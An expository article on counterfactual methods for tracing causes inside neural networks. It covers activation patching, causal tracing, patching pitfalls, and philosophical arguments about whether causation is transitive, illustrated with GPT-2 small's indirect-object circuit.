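# Counterfactual methods for tracing causes several steps back in neural networks

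## Networks as causal graphs and the counterfactual test

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone who has a copy of the network can record every number along the way. The record alone is not enough to determine which of those numbers mattered for the result. To try to find out, a researcher using a counterfactual method changes one internal value, runs the later steps again and compares the new output with the old one. Counterfactual methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research in which people try to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out. Their notion of a cause comes from philosophy, and their formalism comes from the study of causal models in statistics and computer science. They are most reliable when the suspected cause comes immediately before its effect, and most of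 their problems arise when several layers of the network separate the two.

### The transformer as a causal graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and much of the work on causes inside them starts from the description in Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately). Every head and MLP computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. Only the heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives weights to that position and the earlier ones, or "attends" to them, and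 copies over part of what the stream holds there. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

Because each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and everything that earlier components wrote. A head in the tenth layer can therefore read what a head in the first layer added, unless a component in between has written the negative of it. Engineers call this arrangement a skip connection, and it lets information pass around any component. Elhage and colleagues point out that one path runs directly from the token's encoding to the unembedding, bypassing every layer. That path can carry only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

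In a network's causal graph, each component is a node (strictly, one node per component per token position), and an arrow runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as structural causal models, in which the variables are the activations (the values that components take on a particular run) and the equations are the functions that the layers compute. The program itself specifies the graph, so researchers don't have to infer it from data as an epidemiologist would, but they don't know in advance which few arrows matter for a given behaviour. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 connections from one head to a head in a later layer, not counting MLPs or token positions.

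### Dependence and intervention

These experiments apply the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis says that if two events both happened, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have happened had the first not happened. This condition holds if the possible worlds most like ours in which the first event is missing also lack the second. Lewis conceded that likeness between worlds is vague and that this makes causation vague too.

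When we reason about those worlds, we must also hold the past fixed up to the moment of the change. Suppose air pressure drops, a barometer falls, and a storm follows. If the barometer had stayed up, the pressure would still have dropped and the storm would still have come. Arguing instead that the pressure must have been high, and so no storm would have come, is called "backtracking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis excluded it because it would make one effect of a common cause count as a cause of the other.

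Causal models evaluate counterfactuals by changing equations instead of appealing to possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if someone has connected the gas, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention on the flame replaces its equation with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention affects only what comes after it in the causal order.

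An intervention on a network overwrites one activation during a run and leaves the function of every other component as it was. Let m(x) be some measurement of the output on input x, and let do(z = z′) stand for setting component z to the value z′. The effect of the intervention is then

m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′)),

which is the form that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use in their survey of the field. An output Y counterfactually depends on a component X if changing X, and letting everything downstream respond, would have changed Y. Nothing can backtrack, because the earlier layers have already run. Lewis's vagueness mostly goes away as well, since the closest alternative is the same run with one value replaced. What remains open is the choice of replacement.

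### Testing an immediate cause

An immediate cause of a node is a component whose output the node takes directly as input. Which causes are immediate depends on how the researcher divides the network into nodes. For example, an attention head is an immediate cause of a later MLP if the whole MLP is one node, but if each of the MLP's neurons is a separate node, the neurons come between the head and the MLP's output.

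Suppose a node c takes input from two other nodes, a and b, and computes c = ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. On a run where a = b = 1, c is 1. Setting a to 0 makes the sum −1, and c falls to 0. Setting b to 0 instead makes the sum 2, and c rises to 2. So on this run c depends on both nodes, with a raising it and b lowering it. We can establish this by recomputing c, without statistics or assumptions about unmeasured causes.

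A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with everything but one value held fixed. Clinical trials have to compare groups because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a deterministic causal model and states that a given input and intervention produce a set of values, not a distribution. Sampling error enters only when someone averages over many inputs or interventions and claims that the average holds generally.

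The result is exact only for the chosen contrast. In the example, lowering a from 1 to 0 lowers c by 1, while raising a from 1 to 2 raises c by 2, because the ReLU cuts off part of the first change. We can therefore say how much a matters to c only after choosing a value to compare a with.

### Reading a component's contribution to the output

For the last step, from the residual stream to the logits, there is a shortcut that needs no second run. The final stream is a sum, and the unembedding gives each token y a vector u such that the logit of y is the product of u with the stream. The logit therefore splits into one term per component:

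logit(y) = u · (token encoding) + sum over heads of u · (head's output) + sum over MLPs of u · (MLP's output).

This is direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the formula and also divides each head's term among the token positions from which the head copied. To measure a component's contribution to the choice between two tokens, we replace u with the difference of their two vectors.

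The formula ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding. The scale depends on the whole stream, so removing one component would slightly change the terms of all the others. Holding the scale at its value from the run makes the terms add up again. Each term is then a narrow kind of counterfactual. It equals the amount by which the logit would fall if that component's output were set to zero in the final sum and nothing else changed.

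*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows what such accounting can measure in current models and what it misses. The paper studies three models of three to four billion parameters that learn, from examples in the prompt, to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". The contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to within 0.05 nats (natural-log units) of the model's own logit for the answer. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads. But the accounting credits whichever component wrote last. About twenty heads in the middle layers record, at each label in the prompt, the class of the preceding sentence, and later heads use that record to pick the right label. Because the record is stored at the label positions and the logits come from the final position, it contributes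 nothing directly to the answer, even though the choice of label depends on it.

### Causes several layers back

In a 12-layer model with 12 attention heads per layer, a head in the second-to-last layer can affect the logits directly or through any of the 12 heads in the last layer, which makes 13 routes if we count only heads. A head one layer earlier has 169 routes, and a head in the first layer has 13¹¹, or about 1.8 trillion. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the same observation about neurons, where the number of paths between two of them grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them.

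A researcher can still run the counterfactual test by overwriting a first-layer head, letting everything downstream respond, and measuring the exact effect on the output. But the result is a single number that combines the effects of all the routes, some of which may raise the output while others lower it. For a neighbouring pair such as a and c above, holding everything else fixed is the same as letting everything downstream respond, because nothing lies between them. Over a longer distance, these are different experiments with different results. A researcher also cannot simply test each link and join the links up, because dependence is not always transitive. Lewis therefore defined causation as a chain of dependences, so that causation would be transitive even where dependence is not.

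### A worked case: the indirect object task

The most thoroughly studied example of such a chain is the one GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, uses for a small grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues named this task indirect object identification and generated many thousands of such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

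They measure success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that makes all names more likely cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports only 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it scores the answer against the whole vocabulary rather than one other name.

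The sentence above is a clean prompt, meaning one that produces the behaviour. A corrupted prompt is a near copy that does not. Wang and colleagues mostly used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that singles out Mary as the answer. Another option is to make Mary the giver, which reverses that information so that the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching, the standard test of a single component, copies activations between such pairs of prompts.

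One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a technique called path patching and identified 26 heads that together do roughly this, which they sorted into seven groups. Head 6 of layer 9 is usually written 9.6, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
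|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred already |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
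| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; several take over the copying when the name movers are removed |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |

GPT-2 small is much smaller than the models of 2026, but some of these head types also appear in larger models. Gao and Gao found duplicate token heads, induction-like heads that match on the class of a sentence, and negative heads that make the most recent label less likely.

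The name movers are immediate causes of the answer, so direct logit attribution finds them. Wang and colleagues found that the dot product of each name mover's output with a name's unembedding vector correlated with the head's attention to that name at above 0.81. Direct logit attribution misses the previous token heads because they make no direct contribution at the position where the answer appears. Their output affects the logits there through an induction head, then an S-inhibition head, then a name mover.

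## Activation patching, the basic test of one component

In activation patching, a researcher overwrites an activation with the value it takes on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, a change in the output suggests that the activation carries information about that difference. Setting the activation to zero shows whether the model needs it, but a single activation may hold several kinds of information, and zeroing destroys them all. Mueller and colleagues trace the popularity of patching to a 2020 paper by Vig and others, who used it to score neurons and attention heads. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for patching without programming. When the user drags the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changes from "Rome" to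 "Paris".

### The procedure

Take the earlier sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt, and the version in which Mary is the giver as the corrupted one. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
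2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, and overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result by dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

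score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. With invented numbers, let the logit difference be 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If copying in one head's clean output raises the corrupted run's difference to −0.6, the score is 2.4 / 6, or 0.4. In the terms of causal mediation analysis, this is a kind of indirect effect.

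In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applies the procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one token position at a time, on a pair of prompts like these. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of a name restores the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where a patch restores the answer shifts to the end of the sentence, which is consistent with the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found in those layers. Nanda also notes that GPT-2 small favors "John" over "Mary" by about one logit, a third of the usual logit difference. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels this bias.

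Every patch needs its own run of the model, so testing neurons one at a time or working with a large model takes a lot of compute. Researchers often use gradient approximations instead.

### Noising and denoising

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising is the reverse. We copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and measure how much of the logit difference we lose. Suppose noising the same head lowers the clean run's difference from 3 to 1.8. The loss is 1.2 / 6, or 0.2, which is half of what denoising gave. The two results differ because the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising.

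*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show how much the results of patching in the two directions can differ. Suppose a component C takes input from A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

| Circuit | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, so we miss A | C falls to 0, so we find A |
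| C = A OR B | C rises to 1, so we find A | C stays at 1, so we miss A |

The same holds for B. Noising therefore finds components that are each necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising finds components that are each sufficient to restore it. In transformers, AND-like structures appear where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structures appear where several heads can do the same job.

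A component can hold relevant information even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. In the AND gate, A holds half of the relevant information, but restoring it does nothing while B is still corrupted. This is a counterexample to Lincroft and colleagues' claim that if a patch from the source prompt leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

In a model with several layers, denoising also favours components near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored clean value already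 reflects the head's output and both words, so restoring that value alone is enough. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing.

### What to put in the component's place

Noising is also called resample ablation. Two simpler methods are zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. The three can give very different results. For example, the node c = ReLU(2a − b) from the previous section equals 1 on the clean run, where a = b = 1. If a averages 0.6 over the dataset and equals 0.9 on the corrupted prompt, zero ablation of a lowers c to 0, mean ablation to 0.2, and resample ablation only to 0.8. All three results are correct, but resample ablation has the smallest effect because a mostly responds to something the two prompts share, which resample ablation leaves unchanged.

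Wang and colleagues used mean activations as replacements in their work on indirect objects. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and others that both zeros and means take the model too far from activations it could really have. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise prefer values from another prompt, mainly because these let the researcher vary one property and hold the others fixed. They add that zero has no special meaning as an activation. However, a narrow contrast will miss whatever both prompts have in common, which is a problem if the aim is to find everything a behaviour depends on.

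### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language and may not affect those that recall the city.

The contrast can also hide components that we know to be important. In the pair of prompts above, every word before the giver is the same. Tokens receive information only from earlier positions, so all activations before the giver are identical in the two runs, and patching them changes nothing. GPT-2 small's previous token heads act at the token just after the first "John", so this pair of prompts cannot reveal their role.

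Zhang and Nanda measured how much the results depend on this choice. They patched each head of GPT-2 small, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second mention of the subject's name with the other name and measured effects by the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, they detected all three name movers with almost every variant of patching they tried.

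The choice of metric also affects which components are detected. A probability cannot fall below zero, so when it starts low, a component that works against the right answer can't lower it much. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03. Patching head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, lowered this by 0.022, which was too little to pass their threshold, but the head was detected using the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was only 0.0005 before patching, and neither negative head was detected using probability.

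Probabilities also exaggerate effects near a tipping point. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The rank of the right answer is even less useful for exploring, because it doesn't change until a patch pushes the answer past a competitor. The logit difference avoids these problems, but a patch can score well on it by damaging the model. In the invented example, a patch that made the two names equally likely would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, without restoring any information about the answer. Checking the two logits separately helps to expose such cases. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can be used instead to compare the whole output distribution with the clean one, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

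### Causal tracing and the location of facts

In the best-known early study of this kind, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations and measured the probability of "Seattle". They called this method causal tracing.

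Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, the one in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs there at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

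The height of the peak depended on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with real alternatives, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and found the peak two to five times lower than with noise. Part of the peak also came from restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did. Restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Layers may have a combined effect that none has alone, so a peak for a window doesn't necessarily mean a peak for its middle layer.

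Noise may also disrupt the mechanism under study. On clean sentences in the indirect object task, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting the prompt with real alternatives, such as another name, wherever the tokens can be made to line up.

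Meng and colleagues used their finding to choose where to edit the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

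ROME worked so well at almost every layer that there was little variation between facts left to explain. But the result held for other models, editing methods and measures of success. Even when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance. Early-to-middle layers were still good places to edit on average, but tracing did not show which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries a fact and where an edit best changes it are different questions, and that causal tracing may still be informative about the first.

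### Activations the model never produces

A whole activation copied from another prompt is one that the model has produced, but the rest of the network still holds values from the first prompt, so the combination may be one that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this. Suppose a model's states for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Combining coordinates in this way is certain to give a point inside the region only if the region is a box aligned with the axes.

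The problem is worse when researchers patch only part of a component. Models often seem to store a piece of information as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. In subspace patching, the researcher changes the activation only along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example of how this can mislead. A network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

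We now run the network on 1 and patch in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on 5. The hidden units of the two runs, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because of the first unit. The patch spreads that difference of 4 evenly over the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction stored x, but the patch produces this output by turning on the second unit, which the network never uses.

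They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used optimisation to look for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that would make the model behave as if the two names had been swapped. Patching the best direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the cut was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the logit difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with cuts of 141%, 128% and 124%. A cut above 100% means that the wrong name's logit was higher on average. They also showed that ROME edits in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers are nearly equivalent to a patch along one direction. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues saw.

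Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of x. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The suspect direction did better, at 2.6. These figures depend on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 for both directions. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction in this network.

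Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the work, so a single one need not change the answer. Their better evidence is that they could find effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one reveals little about what the layer has learned.

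Grant and colleagues describe a similar failure with a more common method, adding the average difference between two classes to an activation. In their small network, class A inputs normally activate one of two units and class B inputs activate neither. Adding the difference to one of the class B states changed the network's answer to A, but only by activating a third unit that is inactive on every natural input. Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third answer, C. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 could produce it.

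A departure from the natural range of activations cannot affect the output if later layers are insensitive to it. Otherwise, whether it matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states are from natural ones and repeating the test in several contexts. Projecting the patched state back among the natural ones removes the false verdict in their example, but the projected state lies halfway between the two natural class-A states, and the network never produces it either. For directions found by optimisation, they add a penalty that pulls patched states towards the average of natural states with the same properties. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without loss of accuracy, though a patch could still switch on a hidden unit.

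Makelov and colleagues advise searching for a direction in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass the stream at a given position. They then advise checking which components write to that direction and which read from it.

### What a positive result establishes

If a patch changes the output and the patched state is realistic, the component matters to the output for this contrast between prompts, but the result doesn't show how. In Nanda's experiment, patching shows where GPT-2 small holds the information about who the giver is. It doesn't show whether the model first detects that the name is repeated and then moves that information to the end of the sentence, or moves the name itself and makes the comparison there.

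Patching a component also doesn't show how its effect reaches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching one component at a time can give the same results for both arrangements.

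## Why dependence does not carry along a chain

An output Y can depend on a component B, and B on an earlier component A, even though Y does not depend on A. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads depend on the induction heads. The name movers may well depend on the induction heads too, but that doesn't follow from these two findings.

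### The boulder and the hiker

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, the hiker sees it coming and ducks, and the boulder passes overhead. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, turns the story into a causal model. Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and Y be 1 if the hiker lives. In arithmetic form, the model is

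B = A

Y = 1 − A(1 − B).

The product A(1 − B) equals 1 only if the boulder falls and the hiker stays upright, and in that case the hiker dies.

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and let B respond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 and leave A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the boulder the hiker would not have ducked, so B depends on A. If the boulder had fallen and the hiker had not ducked, the hiker would have died, so Y depends on B. But without the boulder the hiker would have lived anyway, so Y does not depend on A.

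The results are consistent because they concern different counterfactual scenarios. The boulder is still rolling when we test whether survival depends on ducking, but removing the boulder removes both the danger and the ducking. The boulder (A) affects survival (Y) through a harmful direct route and a protective route through ducking (B), and on this run the two cancel.

A network can contain the same structure. As long as A and B are 0 or 1, A(1 − B) equals ReLU(A − B), so a single neuron can compute it. Suppose an early head writes a signal that would lower the logit of the right answer, and a later head reads that signal and writes something that blocks it. Ablating the later head makes the answer wrong, but ablating the early head removes both the signal and the later head's response to it, so the answer does not change.

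Dependence can also fail to carry along a chain when there is only one route. In an example by Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. Let P be 0 if he doesn't press the detonator, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. P depends on the bite, which changed it from 1 to 2. The explosion depends on P, because setting P to 0 would have prevented it. But the explosion doesn't depend on the bite, because P would have been 1 without it and the bomb would still have exploded. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition.

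### Is causation transitive?

Philosophers agree that dependence fails to carry over in these cases, but they disagree about whether causation does. By Lewis's definition, a chain of dependences is enough for causation, so the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival. He wanted chains because of cases with a backup, such as one where a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in mid-air, and the bullet depends on the shot.

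Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, defends the consequence. He describes the counterexamples as contests in which Black makes a move and Red wins by countering it. He concludes, with some ambivalence, that Black's move caused Red's victory. He thinks we resist this partly because moves like Black's usually help Black, and partly because Red would have won anyway. But anyone who counts the trainee's shot as a cause has already accepted that an effect need not depend on its cause. He adds that historians trace chains of events and conclude that the earlier events caused the final one, even though over long intervals they can know very little about what would have happened otherwise.

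Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reject one step in this defence. Lewis reasons that Black's move caused Red to win in one way and not another, and therefore caused Red to win. They reply with an example in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and it burns in June instead. On their account, the rain caused the fire to happen in June, but it did not cause there to be a fire. They test for dependence while holding some other variables at chosen values, subject to rules that protect the process under study. This definition handles the usual backup cases without chains, which removes much of Lewis's reason for wanting them.

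Hitchcock reaches a similar position using what he calls active routes. A route from A to Y is active if Y depends on A when we hold every variable on the other routes at its actual value. The trainee's shot has an active route to the death, because if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held back, the victim would have lived. The boulder has no active route to Y. On the direct route, we hold B at 1, and Y stays at 1 whatever A does. On the route through B, the direct route has no variable to hold fixed, so we are testing for plain dependence, and Y does not depend on A.

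This verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Hitchcock considers adding a variable C for the boulder's presence one metre from the hiker's head, with C = A and Y = 1 − C(1 − B). If we hold C at 1 and set A to 0, the hiker doesn't duck and dies, so the route through B becomes active. Hitchcock leaves C out because the test requires a boulder to appear in mid-air without having fallen, which he considers too far-fetched to take seriously. In a network, a researcher can easily run the corresponding experiment by freezing the direct signal from A while letting B respond to a change in A, as in path patching. By Hitchcock's definition, A would then be a cause of Y, provided we take seriously a mixed state that the network may never produce by itself.

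Hall responds in *Two Concepts of Causation* by distinguishing two kinds of causation. He describes a fighter pilot, Billy, who shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot down Suzy's bomber. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and has no effect on her. Hall argues that such cases conflict with the ideas that causation is transitive, that it works through a continuous series of intermediate events, and that it depends only on the intrinsic character of the process. He concludes that these principles hold for "production", in which one event helps to bring about another, and that dependence is a separate relation that can involve absences.

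Halpern and Pearl doubt that absences explain the failure. They use another of Hall's stories, in which a patient needs one dose of a medicine and would die from two. Monday's dose prevents a dose on Tuesday, and the lack of a Tuesday dose keeps the patient alive, but the patient would also have lived without Monday's dose, by getting Tuesday's instead. They then change the story so that stopping the treatment once it has begun would kill the patient. The middle event is now a treatment instead of the lack of one, and dependence still does not carry along the chain.

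In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens try to keep as much transitivity as they can. They start from the principle that if an event caused an effect, its absence would not also have caused that effect. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the right-hand track to the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The switch sent the train left, and the left-hand track took it to the station, so by transitivity the switch caused the arrival. If she had left the switch alone, the same reasoning would make her inaction a cause of the arrival. They therefore let causation carry along a chain unless the absence of the first cause would also have contributed to the effect. In the boulder case it would have, because the absence of a boulder is enough to keep the hiker alive.

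The choice between these views affects how a researcher reads a diagram of a network more than which experiment they run. On Lewis's view, A is a cause of the output if a chain of dependences leads from A to the output. But a researcher who wants to change the output by changing A needs the output to depend on A, and no one in the dispute thinks a chain guarantees this.

### When dependence does carry over

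Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when we can trust a chain. He considers only counterfactual dependence, and evaluates every change against a fixed background, which for a network means the same input. Suppose that B depends on A, that Y depends on B, and that Y actually has the value y. Then Y depends on A exactly when we can find values a′, b′ and y′ such that:

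1. setting A to a′ gives B the value b′;
2. setting A to a′ and B to b′ together gives Y the value y′;
3. y′ is different from y.

Testing whether Y depends on B involves changing only B, while this condition involves changing A and B together. In the boulder example, the only alternative value of A is 0, which makes B equal to 0. Y is still 1 when both are 0, so the condition fails. The condition is exact, but it nearly restates the claim that Y depends on A, and checking it requires the experiment we hoped to avoid by joining the links.

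Halpern therefore gives two sets of conditions that are easier to recognise. One applies when every variable has a default value, as in billiards, where the default is that nobody plays a shot and no ball moves. Dependence carries over if Y is not at its default, keeping A at its default keeps B at its default, and keeping both A and B at their defaults keeps Y at its default. These conditions are hard to apply to an attention head, which has no natural default. A learned feature has a natural default of zero, or inactive, but setting an earlier feature to zero will often leave a later one active, because the later feature has other inputs.

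The other set has only two conditions:

- A can produce every value of B. For each value that B could take, some value of A gives B that value.
- B is a bottleneck. Every route from A to Y passes through B.

Together, these conditions guarantee that Y depends on A. Since Y depends on B, setting B to some value b′ would change Y. By the first condition, some value of A would give B the value b′. Because A can affect Y only through B, setting A to that value changes Y just as setting B to b′ would. In Halpern's example, a student's grade determines which university accepts her, which determines where she moves. Her grade affects where she moves only through the university, and with a lower grade she would have moved elsewhere.

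Neither condition is enough alone. The boulder determines whether the hiker ducks, but ducking isn't a bottleneck, because the boulder can also hit the hiker. Pressing the detonator is a bottleneck, but the dog bite cannot produce every value of P. If B depends on A and has only two values, A can produce both, so the first condition holds automatically.

### Why single components rarely qualify

Mueller argues that neurons, attention heads and learned features will rarely meet these conditions. A component usually takes input from many others, so no single one is likely to control its value completely. In the earlier example, c = ReLU(2a − b), setting a to 1 gives c = 2 when b is 0, but when b is 1, a must be above 1 to give the same value.

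The bottleneck condition is even harder to meet. If B is one neuron in a hidden layer, information from A can also travel through the other neurons in that layer or skip the layer. So when a later head reads an earlier head's output, that output can usually reach the logits by other paths too.

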